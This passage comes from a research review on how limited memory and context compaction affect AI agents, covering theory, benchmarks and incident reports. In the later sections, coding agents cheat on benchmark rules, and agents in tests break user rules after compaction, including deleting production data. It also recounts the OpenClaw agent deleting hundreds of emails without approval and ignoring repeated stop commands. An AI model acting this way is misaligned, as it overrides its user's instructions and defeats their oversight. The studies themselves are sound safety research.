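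Kumar and colleagues still expect a limited agent to have regret that never disappears. They also argue that a world with fixed rules can look to such an agent as if it were changing, so the agent has to keep adapting. In more traditional accounts of machine learning, an agent learns a fixed set of facts and then stops.

A hypothetical courier delivers to 1,000 doors in ten districts of 100. Each door has its own code, which never changes. The courier spends 30 days in one district, visiting every door there daily, then moves to the next, and returns to the first after ten months. The courier can remember only 100 codes at a time and has to ring the bell at any door whose code they don't remember.

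A courier who learned the first 100 codes and then stopped learning would have the right code for only one month in ten. One who replaces the old codes in each new district has to ring each bell once at the start of the month, but then knows the codes for the other 29 days, or about 97% of deliveries. This courier keeps ringing 100 bells every month, while a courier with unlimited memory rings 1,000 during the first ten months and none after that.

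All three claims about bounded memory are true of this courier, who discards information, later needs some of it again, and never catches up with the courier who remembers everything. This happens even though nobody is working against the courier and no new doors appear. The result depends on the courier having more useful facts to remember than it can store, and on changes over time in which facts are useful.

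Without that second condition, constant adaptation would be pointless. Suppose each delivery goes to one of the 1,000 doors at random. A courier who keeps the same 100 codes forever has the right one 10% of the time, and replacing codes doesn't improve on that. The courier still does much worse than one with unlimited memory, so a memory limit can cause permanent regret even when permanent adaptation isn't worthwhile.

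Abel and colleagues proved that every bounded agent's behaviour eventually converges. The courier's endless adapting is consistent with this proof because the smallest number of states needed to reproduce its future behaviour can stay the same while the codes keep changing.

Whether the courier does worse also depends on whom the courier is compared with. No courier with room for only 100 codes could do better on this route, so regret measured against the best courier of the same capacity is zero. That comparison is a fairer way to judge the courier's strategy, but the comparison with unlimited memory is more useful to an employer deciding whether to buy a notebook.

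### Is the world too big?

The "big world hypothesis", which Javed and Sutton named in 2024, is the idea that the world is much bigger than any agent in it. If it is right, agents are usually in a position like the courier's. Orton (2023) argues in *Computationally Bounded Rationality From Three Perspectives* that a robot whose environment is the entire world will never know it well enough to work out the best way to behave, so it has to keep learning and adapting.

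Researchers often represent this idea by giving the agent an explicit limit, such as a fixed number of parameters. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue that such limits can be arbitrary and hard to build into a model, and may reduce the benefit of giving the agent more capacity. They instead describe a setting in which the agent is part of its environment and is therefore limited however large it is. This weakens the reply that the owner can always add memory.

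But a big world doesn't always create a big need for memory. The car-park machine is in the same big world and needs only 9 bits. If every door code were the house number, the courier could replace 1,000 codes with one rule. The hypothesis is most convincing for agents with very broad goals, because they can nearly always use another fact. For an agent with a narrow job, someone has to show that the job itself depends on more of the past than the agent can store.

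The results also rely on quite different assumptions:

| Situation | Does it need an adversary? | Does it need endless new tasks or facts? | What happens on a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-park barrier | No | No | No mistakes |
| Two coins | No | No | The error never reaches zero, but is tiny with one byte |
| Experts, costs fixed in advance | No | No | Average regret can vanish, if memory grows slightly |
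| Experts, costs that respond to the agent | Yes | No | Below about √n memory, no guarantee that average regret vanishes |
| New tasks seen once each | No, but it needs worst-case tasks | Yes | Any fixed memory eventually becomes too small |
| Courier with 1,000 codes | No | No, only more facts than fit | The same loss every month |

The two-coin result is the most general argument that finite memory permanently reduces an agent's performance, but the loss is negligible for any realistic memory. The loss is large when the agent needs more information than it can hold, or when someone exploits its limits. Defenders of the unbounded model can fairly say that more memory would help the courier, but one more bit per state variable would only delay the problem for an agent facing an endless supply of unrelated tasks.

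## Does external storage remove the bound?

Most language-model agents can write files, so an agent whose context window is full can still store more on disk. Defenders of the unbounded model cite this against the finite-state view, and the theory of computation largely supports them. In practice, though, an agent also has to use resources to read what it stored, find the part it needs, and have some reason to trust it.

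### Writing to the world

A Turing machine is a finite-state machine with a tape, and only the tape's contents grow. A finite-state agent that can make marks in its surroundings and read them later is much like a Turing machine, whether the marks count as part of the agent or part of its environment.

An agent with a fixed number of states cannot keep reporting forever whether it has received as many red signals as green ones. It can if it starts at a post on an endless road and takes one step east for every red signal and one step west for every green one. The counts are equal exactly when it is back at the post. The agent needs no memory of its own, because its position on the road stores the difference between the counts.

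Whether external storage removes the bound depends on the environment. The road has to be long enough, the post has to stay where it is, and the agent has to be able to see it. If an agent's actions don't affect what it observes later, it has only its own states, and the limit on how many pasts it can tell apart applies in full. If the road is 1,000 steps long, the agent and the road together are a larger finite-state machine. Real disks are finite too, but their limit can be very large, since even a cheap memory card can hold a century of notes.

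### Language models that run a universal machine

A language model that reads a limited number of tokens and always gives the same output for the same input is equivalent to a finite-state machine. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that external storage takes an existing model beyond this limit without retraining. The model was Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, and the storage was a dictionary, a table that holds a value under each name.

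A short program connects the two. It fetches the current instruction from the dictionary, fills in any stored values the instruction uses, and sends the text to the model. The model outputs assignments, such as a new value to store or a change to a counter, and the program carries them out. One assignment always specifies the next instruction. Schuurmans limited the program to what a finite-state machine can do, so that it could not be the source of the extra computational power.

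The system ran a universal Turing machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape. This one has 15 states and two symbols. When it reads a 0 in state A, for example, it writes a 0, moves right and enters state B, so the model has to reply with those three assignments. One state does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so the model can receive only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans tried all 29, and the model answered every one correctly. Because the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, these checks prove that the simulation is correct for a run of any length.

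The proof assumes that the dictionary can grow without limit and that the model always picks its most probable output. Finding prompts that worked also took some effort. Several other models failed, and Flan-U-PaLM could not reliably follow "if, then, else" instructions, so Schuurmans rewrote them all as "if, then".

The construction is also extremely slow because the model receives only one symbol of the tape per call. At one call per second, reading a two-megabyte transcript once would take about six months.

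*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) does not use the dictionary. Normally a language model adds each new token directly after the text it has just read. In this version, the model reads a short window at the beginning of a long string, adds the new token to the far end, and moves the window forward by one symbol. The model will therefore reread anything it copies to the end when the window reaches it.

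Logicians have known since 1963 that a system of this kind, called a Lag system, can carry out any computation. Schuurmans and colleagues translated the same 15-state universal machine into 2,027 rules, each of which depends on just two neighbouring symbols. They then found a single set of instructions with which Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026), a follow-up, turns the construction into a general procedure for proving what a language model can compute.

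Whether the memory is unbounded depends on a small group of these rules, the ones that make the model produce two symbols in one step. The model must sometimes use them to simulate a full Turing machine, because each use adds a new square to the tape. If the model always produces exactly one symbol per step, the string never gets longer, and the system is a linear bounded automaton, a Turing machine restricted to the stretch of tape its input occupied.

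The 2024 result needs no dictionary or controller, but something outside the model still has to store the part of the string that the window doesn't cover. The result also assumes an unusual way of generating text. For a string of n symbols, moving the simulated machine's reading position one place to the left takes 2n steps, and moving it one place to the right takes on the order of n³. With 1,000 symbols, that is 2,000 steps to move left and roughly a billion to move right.

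### How long the context window has to be

Other researchers have asked how much an agent could do with its context window alone. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) considers a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, that stays the same size while its window grows with the input. The paper proves that, for inputs of length n, such a transformer with a window of length proportional to s(n) can solve the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s(n).

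Earlier proofs of this kind needed a window that grew with the number of steps. Under this theorem, the window only has to grow in proportion to the memory used, provided that the input also fits. If a computation takes a trillion steps but only ever uses 1,000 squares of tape, the window has to be proportional to 1,000 instead of a trillion. A million-token window is therefore enough for some very long computations. But if a task's memory need keeps growing, the window has to grow with it, so a fixed window still limits what can be computed.

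The older constructions also needed on the order of s(n) tokens of intermediate text for every step of the machine they simulated. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, reduced this to s(n)^c, where c can be as small as one likes if the transformer is large enough. With a million squares of memory and c = 0.1, that is about four tokens per step instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. Both papers prove that suitable transformer weights exist, but not that training would find them.

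| Result | What serves as the tape | What has to grow | What else it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuurmans | A dictionary outside the model | The dictionary | 29 correct replies that never vary |
| Schuurmans and colleagues | A string that the window moves along | The string | 2,027 correct replies that never vary, and an unusual way of adding text |
| *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* | The context window | The window, in line with the memory needed | Suitable weights, and a lot of intermediate text |
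| Li and Wang | The context window | The window, in line with the memory needed | Suitable weights, and a larger transformer for greater speed |

These results show that, in principle, having finitely many internal states does not restrict what an agent can compute if its storage can keep growing. But unlike a Turing machine, an agent that keeps notes on a disk has no rule that determines exactly what to read next, and something other than the agent may change its notes.

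### The cost of rereading a history

An agent that saves its full transcript could in principle go back to it for every query. But Tirmazi and colleagues calculated that a fresh 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history costs $13 with Claude Fable 5 and takes about 26 minutes to write. Reading the history costs $8, at $10 per million tokens, and writing the summary costs $5, at $50 per million.

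Many providers charge less for text that the model has processed recently. That could reduce the $8, but not the $5 or the 26 minutes. An agent that answered 100 queries this way, one after another, would spend up to $1,300 and about 43 hours.

The cost also grows quickly with the length of the history. Suppose an agent rereads its whole history to write a new summary each time the history grows by 10,000 tokens. By 800,000 tokens, it has written 80 summaries and read 32.4 million tokens, which costs $324. Reading every token once would have cost $8. A history ten times as long would cost about 100 times as much to reread, and it would no longer fit in the window.

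Tirmazi and colleagues point to "context rot", the tendency of language models to reason less well as their input gets longer. Even if price were no concern, an agent might therefore do better with only the 10,000 tokens it needs than with a full window of 800,000 that includes them.

Prices may fall, and no sensible designer would have an agent reread everything each time. If the agent knows the answer is in one particular 10,000-token file, reading that file costs ten cents, and nearly all of the saving comes from knowing which file to open.

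### When one result is missing

In some experiments on compaction, saving the full history to a file did not raise agents' task scores, so having information on disk does not guarantee that it will help. The reason is hard to identify from ordinary tasks, because an agent might fail because it lacks information or because the task is difficult. Mehrotra and colleagues built a test framework called LACUNA to separate these two causes.

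A typical LACUNA task has 64 steps. At each step, the agent gets a new input and only then learns which earlier results to combine it with. In the most tightly controlled experiments, the experimenters clear the context after every step, then supply the task's rules and only the most recent results. Supplying fewer results removes information without making the arithmetic harder. The experimenters first check that each model can do the task with all the information available. In this check, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no errors on the addition task. GPT-4.1 Mini got only 4% of the answers right, so the experimenters excluded it when measuring the effect of memory on that task.

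In the simplest task, the agent alternates between storing a four-digit number and recalling one that it stored recently. When the number it needed was missing, the four models answered correctly 11.3% of the time on average. Accuracy rose to 100% when the experimenters put the missing number back, but fell to 0% when they instead added an irrelevant number of the same length. The improvement therefore came from the content of the added text rather than its length.

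The 100% is not surprising, since the missing number is the answer in this task. The models that got the irrelevant number presumably repeated it. The paper attributes the 11.3% to lucky guesses, which is hard to believe when there are 10,000 possible numbers.

The addition task, in which the agent adds each new number to two of its last 16 answers, is a better test. The table shows how the three stronger models did as the experimenters supplied fewer results.

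| Recent results supplied | Storing and recalling | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 88% | 29% |
| 8 | 77% | 16% |
| 4 | 67% | 9% |

The scores for storing and recalling look better partly because half the steps only involve storing a number, which needs no memory. But the main difference is that a wrong sum becomes an input to later sums. In one run with 12 results available, the agent first lacked a number at step 14. It then made 19 errors at steps where a number was missing, and another 26 at steps where it had every number it asked for and added them correctly, but one of them was already wrong.

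The models also handled missing answers differently. At one step where an earlier answer was missing, the correct result was 6392. GPT-5.6 replied 3090 without comment. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that the answer it needed was unavailable, then continued anyway. Neither could have looked the number up in this experiment, but an agent with files to search must notice that something is missing before it will search them.

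### Choosing what to keep and how to store it

Mehrotra and colleagues also gave agents enough room for everything they needed and varied the rule for what to keep. In the addition task, only the last 16 answers can matter. One agent kept exactly those and scored 0.934. Another agent with the same amount of room dropped the least recently used answer whenever it ran out of space, and it scored 0.410.

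This second rule, "least recently used" (LRU), works badly here because how recently the agent used an answer has little to do with whether it will need it again. The rule may drop an answer from 10 steps ago that the agent has not used yet, and keep one from 20 steps ago that it used recently but can never need again. On average, the agent lacked a number it needed at 13.3 of the 64 steps, and errors spread from those steps. Restoring the missing numbers raised its score to 0.934, the same as with the other rule, while supplying irrelevant numbers raised it only to 0.444. Without the restored numbers, the LRU agent needed room for 32 answers to do about as well as the other agent did with 16.

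LRU does much better when an agent needs a few items again and again. In one such task, with room for only four items, LRU had kept the needed item 44% of the time, compared with 11% for a rule that did not adapt to what the agent had been using. A rule that works well for one task may therefore work poorly for another, so a designer who doesn't know what an agent will need can't be sure of choosing a good one.

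The format of the stored information also matters. With the same LRU rule, accuracy was 26 to 33 percentage points higher, depending on the model, when agents stored their results under labels in a table instead of as ordinary text.

Developers can also buy or download a ready-made memory system. Mehrotra and colleagues tested four of them, with these average scores across all four models:

| Task | Graphiti | A-MEM | Mem0 | Letta |
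|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a recently stored number | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 0.370 |
| Look up any of 16 labelled numbers | 0.986 | 0.949 | 0.512 | 0.177 |
| Add a number to two earlier answers | 0.767 | 0.436 | 0.367 | 0.370 |
| Report the largest number at the end | 0.969 | 0.955 | 0.923 | 0.016 |

The last row is the most telling. Its task requires the agent to remember only one number, so a shortage of space can't explain Letta's poor result. In the addition task, Graphiti's 0.767 is about as good as one could expect, because one of the four models could hardly do the sums even with full information.

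The range of scores shows that "the agent has external memory" is a very incomplete description of an agent. The scores are not a fair ranking of the products, though, because the products did not all have the same storage limits, and each score depends on how well the models used the system's commands and submitted their answers, as well as on what the system stored.

### Stored facts that are out of date

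In LACUNA, a stored number stays correct, but facts about a project often change. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (Orogat and Mansour, 2026) describes how a simple store goes wrong when they do. An agent records that a website is due on March 15. A week later it records that the deadline is now April 20, without removing the first record. If someone asks for the deadline, the agent searches for records that resemble the question and may well find the old date.

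Deleting records to save space can remove ones the agent still needs. Many systems delete the oldest records first, so they may lose a deadline but keep a newer note about lunch preferences. This can happen even if people often ask about the deadline, because looking up a record doesn't change the store.

Orogat and Mansour propose keeping all the values of a fact together, with the current one marked and the older ones still available, and raising a record's priority whenever the agent uses it. They argue that systems built on the ordinary database operations of creating, reading, updating and deleting single records can't meet all their conditions for a correct memory. They call these arguments "structural claims, not theorems", and an ordinary table with one row per project would be enough for the deadline alone. The problem is much harder when an agent writes free text about whatever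 comes up, because someone or something has to recognise that two differently worded notes are about the same fact. Raising the priority of records that the agent uses would also make a wrong record harder to get rid of if the agent keeps finding it.

### Rebuilding a lost result

An agent that can't find a result may be able to work it out again. If the agent has also lost the earlier results it needs for this, it must work those out first, and so on back to something it still has. Mehrotra and colleagues use the term "recovery cone" for everything the agent has to recompute to recover a result.

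Researchers measured recovery cones in 64-step tasks in which each result depended on up to one, two or four earlier ones. Fetching a stored result always takes a single read. Recomputing it took an average of 13 calculations when the limit was one earlier result, 38.5 when it was two, and 45.3 when it was four.

Those figures assume that the agent calculates each missing result once and then reuses it. Without reuse, the averages were 13, about 44,000 and about 11 billion. The difference is large because the same early results go into many later ones. For example, if each result depends on the two before it, rebuilding the thirtieth takes 30 calculations with reuse and about 1.7 million without. But reuse requires memory for the intermediate results, and an agent that has to rebuild results because it is short of memory may not have room for them.

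In 88 trials, language models had to choose which earlier results to read while a program did the arithmetic. They succeeded in 69, always with the smallest possible number of reads. In the other 19, they stopped before they had everything they needed.

### Memory demand in real coding work

To see whether this matters outside artificial tasks, Mehrotra and colleagues built a second tool, VESTIGE, which analyses the logs of finished coding runs. It links each action to the files that the agent read or changed, and uses the files changed in a known correct fix to identify which actions led towards a solution. It then estimates how many tokens of the file content available to the agent at each moment would still be used for the fix. The highest estimate in a run is called the run's peak demand.

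The researchers applied VESTIGE to 72,562 runs from three collections. Average peak demand was about 4,500 tokens in the largest collection, 9,000 in the second and 73,000 in the smallest. Runs with higher demand failed more often, but harder tasks might both require more information and fail more often for other reasons. After the researchers adjusted for run length and task difficulty in 3,592 runs of the OpenHands coding agent, each doubling of peak demand multiplied the odds of failure by 1.016, which is not statistically distinguishable from no effect (p = .191). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.992 to 1.041, so even a tenfold increase in demand would probably raise the odds of failure by no more than about 14%.

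This null result counts against the view that agents mostly fail because they run out of memory. It is weaker evidence against the view that memory matters when a task needs more than the agent has, because a few thousand tokens fit easily into a 128,000-token window. The measure is also rough because it covers only what an agent used. If an agent never opened the relevant files, VESTIGE records its demand as zero.

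These 3,592 runs were also unusual because in each one a tool had cut off its output and hidden a line that the correct fix changes. Agents that saw the hidden line later, but before they first edited the file, solved 48.5% of their tasks, compared with 35.8% for agents that did not see it. This gap also disappeared once the researchers controlled for task.

One result suggests that agents have trouble finding information again. In 4,987 runs, agents that failed were about 5% less likely to reread a relevant file for each doubling of the amount of text since they had read it, relative to successful agents and to other files. They may have lost track of those files, but they may also have remembered the contents or been following a different idea. A second way of measuring the gap gave a similar result, but it was not statistically significant.

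### Records that may have changed

When a Turing machine returns to a square, it finds whatever it last wrote there, but an agent's files are part of its environment, where other programs and people can change them. AIXI and similar models avoid this problem by keeping the agent's history where the environment can't reach it. Orseau and Ring removed this protection in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*. In their model, whatever the environment produces at one step becomes the agent's entire memory at the next. That memory might be a true record of everything so far, a shortened record, or a complete invention. They asked whether an agent with unlimited computing power could ever tell which it had.

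Their first theorem states that an agent can sometimes prove that its recorded history is false. A deterministic agent can take the observations in its record, calculate what it would have done in response, and compare this with the recorded actions. For example, if an agent's policy never lets it delete a file without asking, it can conclude that a log that shows it deleting one without asking is false. But the test misses a false observation if the recorded actions match what the agent would have done in response, and an agent that chooses partly at random can rarely be certain what it would have done.

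The second theorem shows that an environment can easily avoid detection. Suppose the environment lets the agent act normally for ten steps, then deletes the last five from its memory and changes the final observation that remains. It repeats this every ten steps. After 1,000 steps, the agent remembers 500 and the environment has altered its memory 100 times. The record looks normal because every action in it is one the agent would have taken.

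Someone who can erase an agent's record of an exchange can learn more about the agent than the agent could discover. For example, a buyer might repeatedly make a sales agent an offer, read the reply, erase the exchange and try a lower offer, and the agent would treat each offer as the first.

A reliable clock would reveal that 500 steps were missing. The forger would then have to invent a history of the right length, made up of actions the agent would have chosen. Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that an environment can still do this any number of times to an agent that seeks rewards or accurate predictions, because such an agent's behaviour can eventually become predictable. They think an agent that seeks knowledge is safer, since nobody can keep predicting what it will do, though they admit that a forger might be able to rearrange a true history without predicting anything.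 Encrypting the record would help only in environments that give the agent some control over its own memory.

The third theorem is about how to act when memory is unreliable. Suppose an agent can press a left or a right button. After each of the first two presses, the environment gives no reward and sets the agent's memory to the same fixed content. From the third press on, the environment compares each press with the second one. If they match, it again gives no reward and resets the memory to that content. If they differ, it gives a reward of 1.

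A deterministic agent always does the same thing when its memory is the same, so it presses the same button forever and earns nothing, however intelligent it is. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin earns an average of one half per press. An agent with a complete and reliable record would not need the coin, because it could see that one button had never worked and try the other. Similarly, the coding agent that restarts after every failure with the same short note reinstalls the same package each time.

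An agent could instead allow that its memory might be false. It would then have to consider every environment that might have produced exactly this memory at some point, without knowing how many steps had passed. Orseau and Ring define the probabilities it would need, but calculating them exactly requires summing over all possible programs, which no real agent could do.

The theorems allow the environment to change anything at any time, but most real storage is safer than that. An operator can keep a log that neither the agent nor outsiders can edit, or store copies on a separate machine. These measures protect against tampering and many kinds of accident, but not against the agent's own mistakes. If the agent wrongly writes in a summary that the tests passed, a secure log will preserve the error.

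## Does forgetting make agents less reliable or less aligned?

An agent that loses part of its history may be unable to finish its task, or may finish it in a way the user had ruled out. In 2026 experiments on context compaction, recent models scored about as well on long tasks no matter how often they compacted, but their summaries regularly left out rules about how to do the work. It is harder to tell how often agents then break those rules.

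### Task scores after compaction

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran coding agents on three sets of long tasks. In PaperBench, the agent writes code to reproduce a published machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a command-line program from its documentation and a copy that the agent can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours to improve a small language model through further training.

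The abstract mentions three models, but the set-up lists four: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The abstract presumably excludes Gemini, which compacted about once per run at most, so its results provide little evidence about compaction. All the agents used the same surrounding program, OpenCode.

When the history reaches a set number of tokens, the program replaces it with a summary. The researchers varied this compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the two GPT models averaged 15 and 28 compactions per run, and Claude averaged about five. At the highest, all three averaged two or fewer.

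Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench at thresholds of 260,000 or more but only 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench scores hardly changed, and the PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support any conclusion.

The number of compactions doesn't fully explain the drop. GPT-5.4's scores held steady even in runs with 16 or more compactions, while GPT-5.3-Codex's scores began to fall after about eight. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries, or that models with million-token windows may have had more training in continuing from a summary. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

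They also compared ways of compacting at the 160,000-token threshold. The table shows the PaperBench scores.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model summarises its own history | baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| The same, with the full history saved to a file | about the same | about the same | 0.24 |
| The same, after removing the model's earlier reasoning | about the same | 0.43 | about the same |
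| A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the summary | about the same | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Saving the full history didn't help any of the three models, although the summary told the agent where to find the file. As the LACUNA experiments showed, an agent has to notice that something is missing before it will look for it. The agent may also have had little reason to look, because all three benchmarks are what Salle and colleagues call "compaction-friendly": the goal stays fixed and most of the agent's progress is already on disk. An agent that has lost track of which functions it has written can open the source code and check.

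Compaction can do far more damage when the answer depends on almost every line of the input. Salle and colleagues cite another study in which a compacting agent built on GPT-5 scored 70.5 on a benchmark for research agents but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, a task of this kind.

These experiments were small. Each combination of task and setting had two runs, and the PaperBench tests used three of its 20 papers. The scores also exclude runs that ended without a valid submission. Such runs were common on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, though no compaction method consistently had more of them than the others.

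### What the summaries leave out

Every ProgramBench task begins with three rules. The agent must not copy the original program into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. After a compaction, the agent can see these rules only if the summary repeats them. OpenCode instructs the model writing the summary to include constraints that should persist.

A rule left out of one summary can seldom be restored in the next. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth.

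Part of this rise may be due to which models compacted most often. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about five compactions per run even at the lowest threshold, so most of the runs that reached a tenth compaction were probably by GPT models, which lost more rules from the start. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's lacked 1.76, and Claude's lacked 0.51.

A language model checked whether each summary still contained each rule. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries without seeing the model's answers and mostly agreed with them. Where they disagreed, the model had usually counted a missing rule as present, so the true losses may be slightly higher.

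Compaction can lose instructions that users gave an agent earlier in a session. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 such instructions from 44 real coding sessions in a collection called SWE-chat. The next summary after each instruction kept 81% of them overall. Only 6% of the instructions about what to build were lost, but 36% of those about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37% of those about what to leave alone were lost. A second model that judged the same summaries put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%, with a similar pattern.

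Salle and colleagues argue that summaries can omit prohibitions because the model writing them focuses on what it needs to continue, and it can continue without a prohibition. Also, unlike a lost feature request, which may leave traces in the code, a lost instruction not to touch a certain file leaves none.

### Whether agents break the rules they have lost

Compaction causes a violation only if the summary omits a rule, the rule later matters, and the agent breaks it when it would have followed it with the rule still in context. Losing a rule that never matters again isn't forgetting in the strict sense.

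Salle and colleagues state in their main text that cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, so rules lost in compaction can't explain it. Their appendix shows that this is true mainly of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 runs with a violation, typically within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps. For the two GPT models, the first violation came after a summary that omitted the rule in question in 15 of the 21 runs with a violation. But these models' summaries nearly always omitted most of the rules, so a violation at almost any point would have come after such a summary.

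A better test compares rules that a summary kept with rules that it lost. Salle and colleagues took the 60 runs without a violation before the first compaction and checked whether agents broke each rule between one compaction and the next. Agents broke a missing rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a rule still in the summary in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). All 26 violations involved the internet.

A difference at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.33). Even that calculation treats every case as independent, although many come from the same run.

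The real coding sessions gave a similar result. Half of the instructions missing from the summaries never became relevant again. Agents violated 7 of the 24 that did (29%), compared with 26 of the 137 relevant instructions that the summaries kept (19%). This difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.28). At the 19% rate, agents would have violated four or five of the missing instructions instead of seven, so compaction may have caused two or three violations among 269 instructions.

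In another analysis, Salle and colleagues gave a score of zero to every ProgramBench or PostTrainBench run that broke a rule. Relative to the average for the task, scores then fell from −0.03 in runs with no compaction to −0.28 in runs with 32 or more compactions. Without this penalty, scores stayed flat. Repeated compaction could produce this pattern by leading agents to cheat without harming their work, but long runs also give an agent more time to cheat. The researchers do not claim that forgetting rules causes violations, and their data are too sparse to rule this out.

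### Sessions designed to test a rule

Ordinary work rarely tests whether an agent follows a particular rule, so Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, built sessions that always do. The agent first receives a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company. It does some unrelated work and is then asked to do something the rule forbids, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. The request includes everything the agent needs to carry it out, so the rule is the only reason not to. A program then checks whether the agent's action broke the rule, for example by looking at the address on the email.

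Chen measures the effect of compaction as

Δ = v(C(H), r) − v(H, r).

Here H is the history, including the rule; C(H) is its compacted version; r is the forbidden request; and v is the probability that the agent carries it out.

The main experiment had 1,323 sessions, divided equally among seven models and seven conditions, so the overall percentage for each condition is based on 189 sessions. No model broke a rule when it could see the full history. After one compaction, agents broke a rule in 30% of sessions. When they had never received the rule, they did what it would have forbidden in 47%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule in 59% of sessions after compaction, while GLM-5.1 never did. In a larger experiment with five of the models, the violation rate rose by an average of 37 percentage points after compaction, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 43.

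Agents never broke the rule in the 90 sessions where the summary kept it, but they broke it in 38% of the 315 where the summary lost it. Some of these sessions included a simulated attacker, who could make the loss of a rule more likely even for models that normally keep it. Chen had three models re-examine 81 sessions with ordinary compaction, and by majority vote the rates were almost the same, at 0% when the rule was kept and 40% when it was lost.

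This correlation might have another cause, since a summary that omits the rule may also be misleading in other ways. Chen tested this by editing summaries for GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it. Restoring the rule to the same summary reduced that to zero.

Chen also had one model act on summaries written by the other. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. DeepSeek broke it in 93% of sessions with its own summaries and 13% with GLM's. GLM had seemed more obedient than DeepSeek mostly because the two models summarised differently.

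Compaction also raised violations far more for local policies than for norms that models learn in training, by an average of 50 points across the five policies and 6 across the four norms. Violations rose by 67 points for a rule that emails must be in English and by 62 for the ban on outside recipients. Compaction did not affect whether agents would disclose a customer's social security number or switch off audit logging. The trained norms are in the model's weights, which compaction does not change.

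Some serious failures increased by more than the average of 6 points. Agents became 14 points more likely to delete data from a production database and 10 points more likely to read a secret login key.

These percentages don't measure how often agents misbehave in normal use, because every session ended with a forbidden request and Chen deliberately had the models write very short summaries. In a separate test, agents broke the rule in 28% of sessions when summaries were limited to 15 words and 7% when the limit was 300. Chen also found rates of 35% to 100% in several widely used agent frameworks, but these came from only 20 sessions for each combination of framework and model, mostly with DeepSeek, one of the models most prone to the problem.

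### Emails deleted without approval

The best-known case of an agent losing a rule involved Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, who connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email in February 2026. The story came from Yue's posts on X. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) dates the incident to 23 February and cites a Business Insider article.

According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted or archived hundreds of emails without asking. She said the workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* adds that the agent was already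 archiving old email from other accounts. A summary of that work could easily have lumped the new inbox in with the rest.

Yue's explanation fits the experiments, but compaction can't explain everything that happened. She told the agent to stop more than once while it was deleting, and it kept going until she ran to the computer and shut it down. She gave those commands after the compaction, so it couldn't have removed them.

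Afterwards she asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction not to act without approval, and it replied that it did and had violated it. This reply is poor evidence that the agent had the instruction in its context all along, because her question had just repeated it.

Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that the incident came up on the main stage at Mobile World Congress, where Kate Crawford, a research professor, asked how anyone can make sure that such agents are rigorously tested. Yue had tested hers for weeks, but testing on an inbox that fits into the context window can't show what happens when the window fills up.

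Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction* with an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They told it to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not approve any deletions.

In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions in which the summary had lost the instruction (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 in which the summary had kept it (8%). The 100 sessions combined 20 random starting points with five wordings of the message to continue, so they are not 100 independent tests.

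Wang and colleagues then measured how often summaries keep such standing constraints more generally. They inserted 15 different constraints into long conversations and research sessions, then compacted the resulting text with several models and methods. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of the constraints.

This is far below the 81% that Salle and colleagues found in real coding sessions, but the two studies tested different things. Wang and colleagues' average covers mostly small open-weight models. It also includes two methods that do not use a language model to write a summary, both of which kept almost nothing. Many of their histories were separate conversations joined together, with the constraint at the beginning, whereas users' instructions in real sessions usually concern the work at hand.

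Wang and colleagues also examined 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software projects, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. In both studies, instructions about how to work were among the first to disappear.

### Is the memory limit to blame?

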